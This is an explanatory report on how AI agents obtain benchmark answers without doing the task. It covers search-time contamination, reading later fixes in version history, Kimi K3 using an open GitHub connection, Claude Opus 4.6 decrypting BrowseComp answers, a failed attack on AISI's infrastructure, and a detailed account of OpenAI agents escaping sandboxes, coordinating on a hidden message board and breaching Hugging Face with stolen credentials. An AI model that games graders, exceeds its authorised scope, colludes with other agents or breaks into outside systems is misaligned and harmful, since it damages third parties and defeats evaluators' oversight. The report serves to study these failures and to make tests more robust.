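# When AI models break into systems to pass a benchmark: how it differs from a wrong answer, how it is detected and how tests can prevent it

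## How a benchmark stores and checks its answers

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which developers use to measure what a model can do. If two AI models attempt a task that neither can solve, one may submit a wrong answer while the other breaks into a computer system, copies the right answer and submits that. A scoring program that only compares answers will fail the first model and pass the second. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026), the company behind ChatGPT, disclosed that models it was testing had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and taken test solutions from its production database.

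Whether a stolen answer earns a pass depends on where the benchmark keeps its answers and what its scoring program checks. Both vary a good deal between types of test.

### One task from start to finish

The OpenAI models were working on ExploitGym, a hacking benchmark. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) describes 898 tasks built from real software flaws that the maintainers had since patched. In each task, the model has to turn a known flaw into a working attack.

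The task starts with a prompt that states the goal and describes the set-up. The model also receives the program's source code, a short description of the flaw and an input that triggers it. By default, the evaluators withhold the patch because it would reveal the root cause.

The model works inside a sandbox, a closed-off computer environment, which here is a container with four processor cores and 8 GB of memory. A language model only produces text, so separate software, called the agent harness, runs the commands the model writes and returns the results. This lets the model read files, run code and send requests to the target, a separate machine that runs the flawed program. The model can also reset the target and try again. The model's network access goes through a proxy that blocks everything except a short list of addresses for installing software packages and build tools. Wang and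 colleagues say they block the rest for security and because a model might look for solutions on the web.

ExploitGym generates a new secret string, called a flag, for each target and stores it there, beyond the model's permitted access. A model that has the right string has therefore presumably run code with privileges it should not have had. A grader is the program, model or person that decides whether a task was passed, and ExploitGym uses two in sequence. First, a program checks the string the model submits. Then another AI agent reads the transcript, the record of the model's actions and the outputs it received, and judges whether the attack used the flaw in question or an easier one.

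The score is the number of tasks that pass both checks. With two hours per task, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved 157 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 120. GPT-5.5 had captured 210 flags, but the judging stage rejected 90 of them because the model had used a different flaw from the one it was given. A score based on flags alone would have been 75% higher. Wang and colleagues also compared two of the judges with human experts on 58 runs. One agreed with the experts on every run, while the other agreed on 56 and accepted two attacks that had used an unrelated flaw.

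### Where the answer key sits

An answer key is anything that reveals the accepted result of a task. In the simplest tests, it is a list of correct answers. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of 445 language-model benchmarks, uses GSM8K as an example. The model reads a grade-school maths problem and writes a short answer, and the grader checks whether it exactly matches the stored one. The grader keeps the list, and the model sees only the question. About 81% of the benchmarks in the review used exact matching for at least part of their scoring, and 41% used nothing else.

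Exact matching is cheap and quick, but it can reject correct answers. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* reports that the company's model Claude Opus 4.5 at first scored 42% on the CORE-Bench benchmark. Among other faults, the grader had rejected "96.12" because the answer key had "96.124991…". The model scored 95% after fixes to the benchmark and a switch to a less restrictive harness. An exact-match grader receives only the answer string, so it has no information about how the model obtained it.

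Coding benchmarks use tests instead of a list of answers. The best known, SWE-bench, uses resolved bug reports from 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets a report and the code from before the fix, and it has to edit the code to fix the bug. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) explains that the edit is graded with two sets of tests, which the model does not see. One set fails on the old code and passes once the bug is fixed. The other passes both before and after the fix, and is used to check that the edit hasn't broken anything else. According to *Characterizing the Failure Modes of LLMs in Resolving Real-World GitHub Issues* (2026), the finished edit is sent to a separate evaluation service with the task's identifier, and the attempt fails if any test fails.

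The answer key to a SWE-bench task consists of the hidden tests and the original programmer's fix, known as the gold patch. Both come from public code repositories. The evaluator can keep them out of the sandbox, but anyone with a web browser can find them in a later version of the software.

Hidden tests can also be wrong. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* audits a harder successor named SWE-Bench Pro and estimates that about 30% of its tasks are broken. One prompt showed a line of text with a single leading space, while the hidden test required two. A model that follows such a prompt exactly will fail, and some tasks of this kind cannot be passed honestly.

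Tests of web research pose a different problem because the model needs the open web to take them. BrowseComp, a widely used test, has 1,266 questions that are hard to solve but have short answers that are easy to verify, according to *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* (2025). The evaluator again holds the list of correct answers. Because a correct answer can be worded in many ways, a second model often compares the model's answer with the listed one; the experiments in *BrowseMaster* (2025) used a small model built for checking answers. If someone posts the questions and answers on a public page, the model could find them during the search it was asked to do.

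In a hacking task, the answer key sits inside the test environment because the task is to retrieve it. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes the usual form, in which the model hacks through a simulated environment to find a flag, within a defined scope and a set of rules. The evaluator wants the model to break in, but only to machines within that scope. Any intrusion would stand out in the other three kinds of test, but in a hacking task, permitted and forbidden attacks can use the same techniques and differ only in whether they stay within scope.

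Flags differ in how long they stay secret. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, uses a benchmark called Cybench, whose 40 tasks come from past hacking competitions. Competitors have published walkthroughs for many of these tasks. ExploitGym uses fresh flags, so a model cannot copy an old string, but it could still copy a finished attack on the same flaw, which would retrieve whatever flag the target holds. Some hacking tests have no flag. In CAISI's version of another benchmark, CVE-Bench, the grader checks the target server for a particular effect, such as the appearance of a certain file.

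### What a score is evidence of

A model's score on 898 particular flaws is supposed to support a wider claim, such as how well the model can attack unfamiliar software. Social scientists call such a capability a construct, which *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes as a quantity that no one can measure directly, as one can measure a person's height. A benchmark therefore uses a set of tasks and a scoring rule to measure it indirectly. Construct validity is the degree to which the resulting score is evidence for the claim. Bean and colleagues found that only 53% of the benchmarks they reviewed came with any evidence of construct validity.

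Much of their review concerns whether the tasks are well chosen, but even well-chosen tasks measure a skill only if the model uses that skill to pass them. When a model answers a maths problem correctly, the evaluator infers that it can reason through such problems. If the model copied the answer, that inference no longer holds, but the score is the same. In its audit of SWE-Bench Pro, OpenAI aimed for failures to reflect genuine limits of the model and for successes to be complete and valid solutions. Faulty hidden tests make failures unreliable evidence of those limits, and unearned passes make successes unreliable too.

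Anthropic recommends grading what an agent produced instead of the path it took, because agents regularly find valid approaches that the designers did not foresee, and a grader that requires particular steps would mark them down. This is right for most purposes, but a stolen answer differs from one the model worked out only in the path, so a grader that ignores the path cannot distinguish them. To address this, Anthropic recommends designing tasks that a model cannot pass without solving the problem, and having people read transcripts before they trust a score.

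Unearned passes also distort comparisons between models. CAISI's *Background* on the problem points out that a loophole in effect penalises models that keep to the intent of the instructions. If two models are equally able, the one that exploits the loophole scores higher.

### What tools and network access change

A model that answers in plain text cannot reach an answer key during the test, because its reply cannot open a file or contact a server. It can work out the answer, guess, or recall it from training.

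An agent works in a loop in which the model writes a command, the harness runs it and returns the output, and the model writes the next command. GPT-5.5 averaged about 375 of these turns per ExploitGym task. Each turn gives the agent a chance to explore its environment, and the ability to write and run code is so general that no designer can list in advance everything an agent might do with it. If the answer key, or a copy of it, is anywhere the sandbox can reach, the agent may find it, sometimes without looking for it. CAISI found that a Cybench solution string had accidentally ended up in a configuration file its agents could read. It also says that internet access is a common cause of such leaks.

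Taking the tools away would change what a test measures, because programmers need to install packages and human attackers have the internet. So most set-ups leave some outside access. ExploitGym allowed package downloads. OpenAI did much the same in its own run, through an internally hosted proxy, and its models used that proxy to get out of the test environment.

### Why hacking tests run with safety filters off

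Developers usually release their models with filters, separate classifier programs that detect and block dangerous requests and outputs. Evaluators often switch these off in hacking tests, and the ExploitGym results show why. When Wang and colleagues turned OpenAI's default filters back on for GPT-5.5, the filters stopped 88.2% of the runs before the model had used a single tool, and the remaining runs never got beyond looking around. A score from those runs would measure the filters, so evaluators couldn't use it to judge what the model could do if someone got past the filters or if the developer's own staff ran the model without them.

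Evaluators want to know the upper limit of a model's capability because they use it to judge how dangerous the model could become. OpenAI says it runs the test without its production classifiers to estimate maximal capability. AISI's *Incident Report*, on a separate case from the same month, describes such settings as common practice in frontier evaluations and says the public never gets the models in this form.

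Besides the filters, training restrains models by teaching them to refuse some requests. The access programmes that Wang and colleagues used do not remove these refusals. GPT-5.4 still declined 36 of the tasks, and GLM-5.1, a Chinese model, declined 23. In OpenAI's July run, the models also had reduced refusals. A capability test of this sort therefore runs a model that is highly skilled at hacking with most of its restraints loosened, and relies almost entirely on the sandbox to contain it.

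### Names for an unearned pass

Reward hacking means earning a reward or a score in a way the designers did not intend, without doing the task. The term comes from reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards a model for success. During this training, the model can drift towards whichever loophole earns the most reward. Many writers now also use the term for behaviour in tests.

Hamin and Edelman, who wrote up CAISI's findings in late 2025, divide cheating on tests into two categories. In solution contamination, a model accesses information during a test that improperly reveals the solution, such as a published walkthrough. In grader gaming, a model exploits a gap in the scoring system to pass without doing the intended task, for instance by disabling the check that a bug would trigger.

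A breach is entry into a system without permission and past a barrier meant to prevent it. A model can contaminate its own test by breaking into a server and copying the solutions, or game the test by breaking into the grader and changing the verdict. Most cases of either kind involve no breach.

CAISI and AISI define cheating differently, so the cheating rates they report are not directly comparable. Under CAISI's definition, a model cheats when it solves a task in a way that subverts what the task was meant to measure, regardless of whether the method was forbidden or what the model understood. AISI counts it as cheating when a model goes out of scope or breaks an explicit rule to take a shortcut, even if the attempt fails.

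Finding answers during a test is separate from the older problem of benchmark data in a model's training set. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examined a 500-task selection from SWE-bench and found that every frontier model it tested could reproduce the gold patch, or exact details of the problem statement, for certain tasks. OpenAI compares this to students seeing an exam beforehand. This also inflates the score, but the model does nothing improper during the test. It opens no forbidden file and contacts no outside server, so a tighter sandbox would not help, and the transcript may look like ordinary work. CAISI notes that a benchmark published after a model's release cannot have been in its training data, but the model can still find the answers during the test.

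## Ways a model can get an answer without doing the task

A model can sometimes get a test's answer key without breaking into anything. The key may appear in an ordinary web search or in files that the evaluator forgot to remove. The barriers a model has to cross in the documented cases range from none to the defences of a company that had no part in the test.

### Finding the answer by permitted search

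In *Search-Time Data Contamination* (2025), Han, Mankikar and colleagues at the data company Scale AI tested three search agents from the company Perplexity on Humanity's Last Exam, SimpleQA and GPQA. These question-and-answer benchmarks mainly test knowledge and reasoning, not web research. The researchers gave the agents the same prompts that models without web access receive and left their search tools on, so searching broke no rule.

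The team logged every source the agents retrieved and marked a question as contaminated if the sources included a copy of the benchmark on Hugging Face. On Humanity's Last Exam, each of the three Perplexity agents retrieved such a copy for about 3.4% of the 2,500 questions. The rate was about 1% on SimpleQA and between 1.9% and 4.2% on GPQA. The study's headline figure of about 3% therefore fits Humanity's Last Exam best, and it applies only to Perplexity's agents. Agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI almost never retrieved a Hugging Face link, possibly because their tools could not read the site's dataset previews.

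Hugging Face users must request access to the official copies of Humanity's Last Exam and GPQA. Other users had uploaded copies without that restriction, and the agents found them. In one log, an agent worked out a wrong answer, compared it with the one in an uploaded copy and submitted the copied answer instead.

Contamination appears to have had only a small effect on the overall scores. Contaminated questions might be easier than the rest, so Han and colleagues reran them with Hugging Face blocked. Accuracy on those questions fell by about 15%. CAISI later reported this as a fall of about 15% in performance, without mentioning that it applied only to the contaminated questions. If 3.4% of the questions lose 15 percentage points, the overall score drops by about half a point. The full runs with Hugging Face blocked also showed only modest drops. Half a point can still matter near the top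 of a ranking, where Han and colleagues note that OpenAI's o3 led its o4-mini by only 2.2%.

Checking web addresses misses answers on other sites and counts pages that show a benchmark's name but not its answers. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, instead had a language model judge whether the retrieved text gave away the answer. They ran Alibaba's Tongyi Deep Research agent on six medical benchmarks. The agent retrieved the answer to about 1% of MedXpertQA questions but to nearly a quarter of those in MedMCQA, an older benchmark that exam-preparation sites and forums have copied widely. Google's Gemini Deep Research visited pages containing both the question and the answer for 60 of 100 questions sampled from another medical benchmark, MedQA.

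Wang, Zhang and colleagues estimate that contamination can inflate scores by up to 4%. The upper figure is rough because it comes from 149 questions in Humanity's Last Exam, and the agent retrieved an explicit answer to only three of them. The estimate also assumes that contaminated and clean questions are equally hard.

In both studies the agents read public web pages, and nobody outside the tests was harmed.

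### Reading a fix in the project's history

Programmers usually keep code in a version-control system such as Git, which stores each change with its date and a description. If the copy of a project in a SWE-bench sandbox still includes later changes, the model can look up the fix without network access. Users of SWE-bench Verified discovered in 2025 that agents were finding information about a project's future this way.

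CAISI then searched its own logs for the same behaviour. It found that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 had searched a project's history for a string connected with the bug it was meant to fix, and had come across a later change to the related tests. The model also viewed later changes in some other runs, but did not open the actual fix in any of them. CAISI therefore found cases of the model seeing information it should not have had, but no case of it copying an answer from the history.

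The clearer cases in those logs involved internet access, which CAISI had allowed so that agents could install software packages. In two of 498 tasks, OpenAI's o3 passed after reading a newer version of the code it was supposed to repair. It could get that version from GitHub, the site where many projects publish their code, or by installing the latest release and reading the files.

CAISI mentions no rule against reading the history, which programmers do all the time. It objects because a programmer fixing a new bug cannot look up someone else's later fix. The only barrier was that the working copy showed the old code, and no outside system was involved. The history did not change CAISI's results, but *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) cites a study in which agents scored lower once they could no longer see later changes.

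### Using a connection left open by mistake

In August 2026, the US start-up Frontier Security reported that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, had fetched the solution to a cybersecurity challenge from GitHub. Frontier had built its sandbox with Inspect, AISI's free software for running AI evaluations.

The sandbox blocked most of the web but allowed connections to a short list of sites so that the model could install packages. GitHub was also reachable. According to Frontier, quoted in *A GitHub Misconfiguration Let Kimi K3 Cheat a Cybersecurity Benchmark* (Paganini, 2026), the model tested its network access, noticed that GitHub responded, downloaded the benchmark's official repository and read the solution from it. *Kimi K3 Reached GitHub During Cybersecurity Test, Exposing Sandbox Gap* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Frontier had not meant to allow internet access. The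 press accounts do not mention any instruction to the model to stay offline.

By Frontier's account, Kimi K3 did not solve the task itself, but a grader that checked only for the right flag would still have passed it. The model got a file that GitHub offers to everyone. According to Bloomberg's report, carried by Insurance Journal (2026), it did not try to break into other companies' websites.

The model brought in a public file over a connection that the sandbox's settings allowed. It did not defeat the sandbox, which still blocked most sites. Many news reports nevertheless called this an escape. Bloomberg's story opened by saying that the model "broke out of a cyber-testing environment", and similar wording appeared in the headlines of The Next Web's *China's Kimi K3 broke out of its test sandbox* (2026) and Engadget's *Chinese AI model Moonshot Kimi K3 also escaped its testing environment*.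 The passages that Paganini quotes from Frontier's report do not support that description. They describe "network egress leaks", meaning outgoing connections that the sandbox should have blocked, and "specification gaming", which means much the same as reward hacking. Engadget's article also includes Frontier's clarification that the model exploited no previously unknown software flaw.

Some reports also gave a wrong impression of whose test it was, including OECD's *Chinese AI Model Kimi K3 Escapes UK Cybersecurity Sandbox* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a database of AI incidents. AISI wrote the software, but Frontier ran the test on its own. An AISI representative told Bloomberg that the software has no inherent vulnerability and that the problem came from how Frontier had configured it.

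Frontier's chief executive, Yaron Singer, concluded that Kimi K3 lacks internal guardrails that would have stopped it from taking the shortcut. The test is weak evidence that Kimi K3 differs from other models in this respect. In CAISI's logs of a hacking benchmark, o3 and GPT-5 used their internet access to look up published walkthroughs of the challenges, and GPT-5 submitted a flag it had copied from one. Frontier itself predicted that any sufficiently capable agent would find such a path if one existed. To show that Kimi K3 is unusual, someone would have to run other models in the same leaky sandbox and compare the results.

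### Recognising the test and decrypting its answers

BrowseComp's answers are available online in encrypted form, and the evaluator cannot turn off internet access because the benchmark tests web browsing. In March 2026, Anthropic corrected the BrowseComp scores of its model Claude Opus 4.6 after finding cases in which the model had identified the test and decrypted the answers.

The Decoder describes a run in which the model went through a list of known benchmarks and ruled out GAIA after checking 122 of its questions. It then used sub-agents, further copies of the model that carry out parts of a job, to search for BrowseComp and its decryption method. Both the method and the key were in public code. The model wrote a program to apply them, but its web tool could not process the encrypted file. It found another copy on Hugging Face and decrypted all 1,266 answers.

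The sub-agents did all of this with permitted tools. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) explains that they were allowed to search the web, fetch pages and run code. The only barriers to the answers were Anthropic's blocklist of websites, which had gaps, and the encryption. The encryption could keep the answers from appearing as plain text in search results, but it could not stop anyone who had found the key from reading them. The sub-agents did not attack or damage any system outside the test.

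Anthropic's improved check for cheating flagged 11 unintended solutions in the run that used sub-agents. The company extended its blocklist and reran those 11 questions, and the model got eight right. This lowered the score from 86.81% to 86.57%, a difference of three questions. In a separate run with a single agent, the check flagged three more solutions. Anthropic marked them wrong without a second attempt, and the score fell from 83.97% to 83.73%. Both counts cover every kind of unintended solution, so decryption alone may have had a smaller effect.

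### Breaking into a protected system

The July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face is an example of getting an answer without doing the task. AISI has described a related, failed attempt that targeted the evaluator's own equipment.

AISI had accidentally misconfigured a hacking task, which made it impossible to solve. The model kept trying to cheat. Eventually it ran code it had written on an outside service on the open internet to try to get into AISI's evaluation infrastructure, which set off a security alert. AISI reports that nothing was damaged or leaked, but says the attempt could have succeeded if the infrastructure had not been built securely.

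This model tried to enter a system that was outside the task's scope and that AISI had protected, whereas Kimi K3 tried a connection and found that it worked. This model's attempt failed, so it could not have earned a pass.

An evaluator's systems may hold both the answers and the grader, so it is not always clear afterwards which one a break-in targeted. Angulo and colleagues note that the published accounts of the Hugging Face intrusion disagree. In its first disclosure, OpenAI said that the models reached an answer key, while an independent investigation found that the attack targeted the scoring system.

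### How the official definitions treat a breach

Neither CAISI nor AISI treats a breach as a separate category. CAISI sorts cases by what the model exploits, into solution contamination and grader gaming. The cases involving web searches, version history, Kimi K3 and BrowseComp all count as solution contamination, because in each the model accessed information it was not supposed to have.

CAISI gives an example of grader gaming from CVE-Bench, where the model has to exploit a known flaw in a server. In one task, OpenAI's GPT-4o was supposed to use the flaw to make the server hang, but it overwhelmed the server with data instead. The grader recorded a success because the server had stopped responding. The model was allowed to attack that machine, so it gamed the grader without a breach. Under CAISI's scheme, breaking into the grader would also count as grader gaming.

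Hamin and Edelman define cheating as a way of "solving the task", so failed attempts do not count. CAISI lists these separately, including guessing a flag and editing test files that the grader restores before scoring. By this standard, the attack on AISI's infrastructure would be listed as a failed attempt, along with wrong guesses.

AISI's definition of cheating includes failed attempts. Its examples of common cheating include both searching the internet for solutions and attacking a system that is not the target, such as the computer the model is running on, so readers cannot tell from a count of cheating attempts how many were attacks.

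The definition also depends on each test's rules. Scale AI's agents broke no rule by searching, so they did not cheat in AISI's sense, although CAISI cites their behaviour as an example of solution contamination. Whether reading a project's history counts as cheating would depend on what the evaluator had prohibited.

Angulo and colleagues come closer to treating break-ins as a separate category. They sort contamination by the protection it gets around, and they divide answers acquired during a test into three levels. The answer may be inside the test environment, on the open web, or reachable only by defeating the environment's isolation. An evaluator can prevent the first by removing answers from the environment and the second by cutting off the network. Cutting off the network is not enough to prevent the third, because the model gets past that control. Angulo and colleagues therefore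 want evaluators to monitor the isolation boundary as well, which can reveal a breach but not prevent it.

The scheme's breach level covers only attempts to obtain answers. These differ from grader gaming in that they change what the model knows about the answer, while grader gaming changes what the grader does with an answer that is already fixed. Because the two call for different remedies, the scheme leaves out grader gaming, and the paper recommends recording the purpose of any breach. The paper also acknowledges that the breach level is based on a single incident. When two outside coders applied the scheme to 29 evaluation documents, they agreed poorly on the category for answers acquired during a test. More than half of the disagreements that remained after a clarification were about whether the category applied at all.

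### Decryption and open connections

The BrowseComp and Kimi K3 cases both seem close to a breach, which requires getting past a barrier without permission.

Claude Opus 4.6 got past a barrier when it decrypted the BrowseComp answers, but it did not enter anyone's system. It downloaded a public file and decrypted it with its own program. It also did not use anyone's credentials, because the key only made the file readable and was not proof of a right to enter a system. Taking the key from a private computer, or using someone else's account to open a restricted copy, would have been a breach.

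The flyingpenguin blog post *Anthropic Says AI Cracked Encryption! The Key Was in the Lock* objects to the story because the key was readily available. This is a fair point about how hard the decryption was, but the behaviour still matters. An agent can come across an answer in its search results by accident, whereas Opus 4.6 identified the test, looked for the key and wrote a program to use it. The difficulty of the decryption is therefore a poor guide to how deliberate the model's actions were.

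Using an open connection is not a breach in itself either. Whether it is one depends largely on where the connection leads. Kimi K3's connection led to a public repository. Frontier had intended to keep the model offline, but its sandbox did not block GitHub. If Frontier had also told the model not to go online, using the connection would have been cheating by AISI's definition, but still not a breach, because an instruction is not a technical barrier.

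If the same connection had led to a private server and the model had logged in with a password it had found, that would have been a breach, no matter how carelessly the network was set up. A private server with no login or other protection is harder to classify, because the model would lack permission to enter but would have no barrier to bypass. Strictly, this falls outside the definition, although the server's owner would have good reason to call it an intrusion.

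| Route and case | What the evaluator ruled out | Barrier | Effect outside the test | Effect on the score | Breach? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted web search (Han and colleagues) | Nothing | None around the unofficial copies | None | About 15% lower on contaminated questions with Hugging Face blocked; small change overall | No |
| Version history on SWE-bench Verified (CAISI) | No stated rule | Working copy showed only the old code | None | None found in CAISI's logs | No |
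| Connection left open (Kimi K3) | Internet access, by intention | Network block that did not cover GitHub | None | Correct flag would earn a pass | No |
| Decrypted answers (Claude Opus 4.6 on BrowseComp) | Use of the answer key, by intention | Incomplete blocklist; encryption with a public key | None | 86.81% corrected to 86.57%, for all unintended solutions | No |
| Attack on the evaluator's infrastructure (AISI) | Anything outside the task's scope | Secured infrastructure | Model ran code on an outside service; no damage | None | Attempted |
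| Hugging Face intrusion, July 2026 | Leaving the sandbox | Sandbox and Hugging Face's own security | Intrusion into an outside company | Accounts differ on whether the breach reached an answer key | Yes |

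## The July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face during a hacking test

The intrusion into Hugging Face is the only completed breach among the cases covered so far. In July 2026, OpenAI models taking the ExploitGym hacking test escaped their sandboxes, found ways to work together and spent about two and a half days inside Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI, Hugging Face and a team of outside investigators have since published detailed accounts, which agree on most of what happened but differ on what the models were trying to achieve. The story that spread in July, that the models were stealing an answer key, is only partly accurate.

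### What an ExploitGym flag proves

Each ExploitGym task starts with a known flaw, which may at first only crash the program or write a few bytes in the wrong place. The model has to build on the flaw until it can run its own code on the target with privileges it should not have. Wang and colleagues chose this goal because it is one of the most severe outcomes of an attack and can lead to stolen secrets or hijacked machines. Of the 898 tasks, 520 involve ordinary programs and libraries, 185 involve V8 (the part of Chromium-based browsers that runs JavaScript), and 193 involve the Linux kernel (the core of the operating system).

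The rules allow only one route, through the flaw named in the task, so a model that uses another flaw or copies a published attack fails even if it captures the flag. Wang and colleagues set this rule because real programs often contain several flaws, some much easier to use than the intended one, and a comparison between models would mean little if each had attacked a different weakness. In the runs that moved away from the intended flaw, Wang and colleagues found that the model had usually come across a more powerful one nearby. Less often, it had treated the intended flaw as useless and searched for another.

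The flag proves that the model broke in only if there is no other way to get the string. The second grader, an AI judge that reads the transcript, is needed to establish which flaw the model used. For most of the models in the study, two judges scored each captured flag, and human reviewers settled disagreements. The judges agreed on 294 of 313 flags.

ExploitGym also lacks a complete answer key, because working attacks are extremely hard to write and Wang and colleagues do not have one for every task. They acknowledge that some of the flaws may be impossible to exploit, in which case there is no correct answer for a model to steal. The benchmark's designers estimate that roughly 30–40% of the targets are impossible, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, a group that evaluates AI models, carried out this investigation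 with Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. OpenAI's technical report on the incident says that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model in the company's own attempts.

### Two models and tens of thousands of agents

OpenAI's run was larger and longer than the published experiments. Wang and colleagues stopped most runs after two hours. OpenAI launched at least tens of thousands of agents in parallel, each a single run of a model on one task in its own sandbox, and many ran for several days. Their instructions included the usual restriction that each agent had to use only the specified flaw or it would fail.

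Two models took part in the intrusion. METR attributes about 95% of the agents involved to a research model that OpenAI used only internally, and about 5% to GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use. In its first statement, on 21 July, OpenAI called the research model a "pre-release model" more capable than GPT-5.6 Sol. A week later it said the model was a research prototype it had never intended to release. In August it described the model as similar in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol and said its training aimed, among other things, to make it persistent and good at working with other agents.

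The internal model and GPT-5.6 Sol both ran with reduced refusals. As METR understands it, the internal model was not one of the safety research models that have no refusals at all or are built specifically to demonstrate dangerous behaviour.

According to OpenAI, the internal model carried out the main chain of attacks on Hugging Face, from the first leak of private data to the theft of source code. GPT-5.6 Sol had a smaller part. One of its agents reproduced an attack that another agent had developed and ran code on a Hugging Face server, and others used stolen credentials to read small amounts of private data.

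### A message board in the software repository

OpenAI meant each agent to work alone and without internet access, but the agents shared an internal software repository, the proxy through which they installed packages.

Agents had misused the repository before. During training runs in May, some had left notes in it asking for missing files, and in June, agents taking ExploitGym had gained administrator rights over it. After an outage on 4 July, OpenAI rebuilt the repository, erasing its messages, and closed the routes it knew about. Its hacking tests resumed on 7 July.

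The new barrier lasted a few hours. Shortly after midnight on 8 July (all times here are UTC), agents reached a public website through the rebuilt repository by exploiting a flaw its maker did not yet know about. That afternoon, agents began leaving messages for one another again. The repository did not separate its users' activity, so an agent exploring it could see that others were at work.

The main message board started at about 23:00 that evening. An agent had spent hours on its task and concluded that the flaw it had to use could not lead to the flag. It realised that other agents might have the same or a similar task, and left a short request for ideas. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted nearly 1,200 messages. One of them wrote "We've found other agents!" in its chain of thought.

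By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents, a small minority of those OpenAI had launched, had used this board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. Most of the messages shared ways to cheat. Some agents with identical tasks formed teams to look for the intended solution, but this also broke the isolation the test relied on.

The agents soon divided up the work. On the morning of 9 July, a new agent introduced itself to the board's founder. The new agent had the same task and a much larger remaining budget, so the founder sent it its notes. The new agent then began assigning work to others, and METR estimates that it issued about a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active. Over the next few days, agents set up personal mailboxes and began using "hold" and "veto" messages to keep others from interfering with shared equipment. After one agent accidentally impersonated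 another, some started signing their messages cryptographically.

These arrangements did not always work. One agent announced a risky step, allowed about 40 seconds for objections and went ahead when none came.

### Entry into Hugging Face

On 9 July, agents took over a test environment that a customer of the cloud company Modal had left reachable from the internet. The environment ran CyberGym, an older benchmark that shares many tasks with ExploitGym. The takeover gave the agents a more convenient connection to the outside than the repository did. Modal's own platform was not compromised.

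The same morning, the agent that had founded the message board noticed a restricted dataset on Hugging Face containing recordings of another company's model attempting CyberGym tasks. It asked the board whether anyone had credentials for the site. About a day later, another agent found and posted working credentials that Hugging Face users had exposed publicly. OpenAI counts 14 such credentials, while METR mentions two. For the rest of 10 July, the agents mostly tried to open accounts and requested access to private datasets, which some owners granted.

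The break-in began at about 04:40 on 11 July, when an agent uploaded a malicious dataset that caused a Hugging Face server to return private data, including credentials for the company's production systems. Other agents repeated the attack and shared the results. At about 16:00, an agent ran its own commands on a production server for the first time, and the others spread from there. OpenAI reports that the agents went from one compromised worker, a process that handles datasets for the site, to administrator-level access across several groups of servers in under 13 hours.

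In total, the agents ran code on 41 production workers and gained full control of at least one of the underlying machines. They downloaded four private code repositories and collected credentials for Hugging Face's internal network, cloud accounts and staff messaging system. On 13 July they altered a private repository and proposed that Hugging Face merge the change into its code, but the proposal was closed without being merged.

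About 700 agents took part. METR looked at 533 that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack began and found that over 90% joined in, some perhaps only briefly. By the afternoon of 11 July, roughly 60% of the board's traffic was about Hugging Face. The agents knew that the attack lay outside their task. One wrote that the user had authorised only the target server, and another declined to take part because it judged the activity malicious. METR found that such concerns rarely changed what an agent did.

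Many of the agents stopped at the same moment, around 01:30 on 12 July, including all 11 that METR identified as the attack's main coordinators. METR suspects that an outside process ended their runs but does not know what it was. The remaining agents continued until Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July.

Hugging Face's reconstruction covers about 17,600 recovered attacker actions between 9 and 13 July, according to the passages skybrian quotes in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*. This is a different measure from METR's count of 70,000 messages and files.

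Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July without naming OpenAI. OpenAI, a Hugging Face customer, asked whether the attack had affected its data. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files while looking into an alert about its own systems, and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. Hugging Face replied that it already had, and on 20 July OpenAI realised that the two companies were investigating the same incident.

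In its July updates, OpenAI reported that the models had used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four services besides Hugging Face during the incident. Agents also attacked OpenAI's own infrastructure during and after the intrusion, and that activity eventually set off the alert.

### What the agents took

Hugging Face's first public notice, *Security incident disclosure* (2026), reported unauthorised access to "a limited set of internal datasets" and to several credentials. The company had found no sign of tampering with its public models and datasets. A longer technical timeline followed on 27 July, adding counts of the attackers' actions and details of the systems they had reached. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, warns that data may have been taken even if the logs that investigators reviewed show no bulk extraction.

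OpenAI's August report shows that agents took benchmark material. On 12 July, they downloaded a private 16 MB archive of CyberGym material, encrypted it and uploaded it in five parts to a public dataset. Later that day, they took a private 731 MB CyberGym file from a user's account, first to the environment on Modal and a few hours later to OpenAI's research environment. One GPT-5.6 Sol agent read ten protected rows of a dataset for evaluating models, and another copied a few rows of a private dataset into a public one.

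These files were relevant to ExploitGym but did not necessarily contain its answers. In CyberGym, a model has to reproduce a flaw by writing an input that triggers it, whereas in ExploitGym it starts with such an input. A standard CyberGym answer would therefore give a model only what the corresponding ExploitGym task already provides. Recordings of other models' attempts might have been more useful, if any of those attempts had gone beyond triggering the flaw.

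In July, OpenAI said that the models had obtained "test solutions directly from Hugging Face's production database". Its August report does not identify any of the stolen material as solutions to ExploitGym tasks. Neither OpenAI nor METR describes a case in which an agent used something from Hugging Face to pass a task, but METR did not carefully examine the agents' final submissions, so such a case could exist. METR reports that the agents' interest in the attack declined partly because they had found little that would help them fool the grader.

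### Stolen answers or clues about the grader

OpenAI's first explanation was that the models were "hyperfocused on finding a solution for ExploitGym" and had looked for secret information they could use to cheat. Newspapers and newsletters turned this into a story about stolen answers. Fortune's *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026) described a plan "intended to steal the answers to the evaluation test", and Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* gave the same account.

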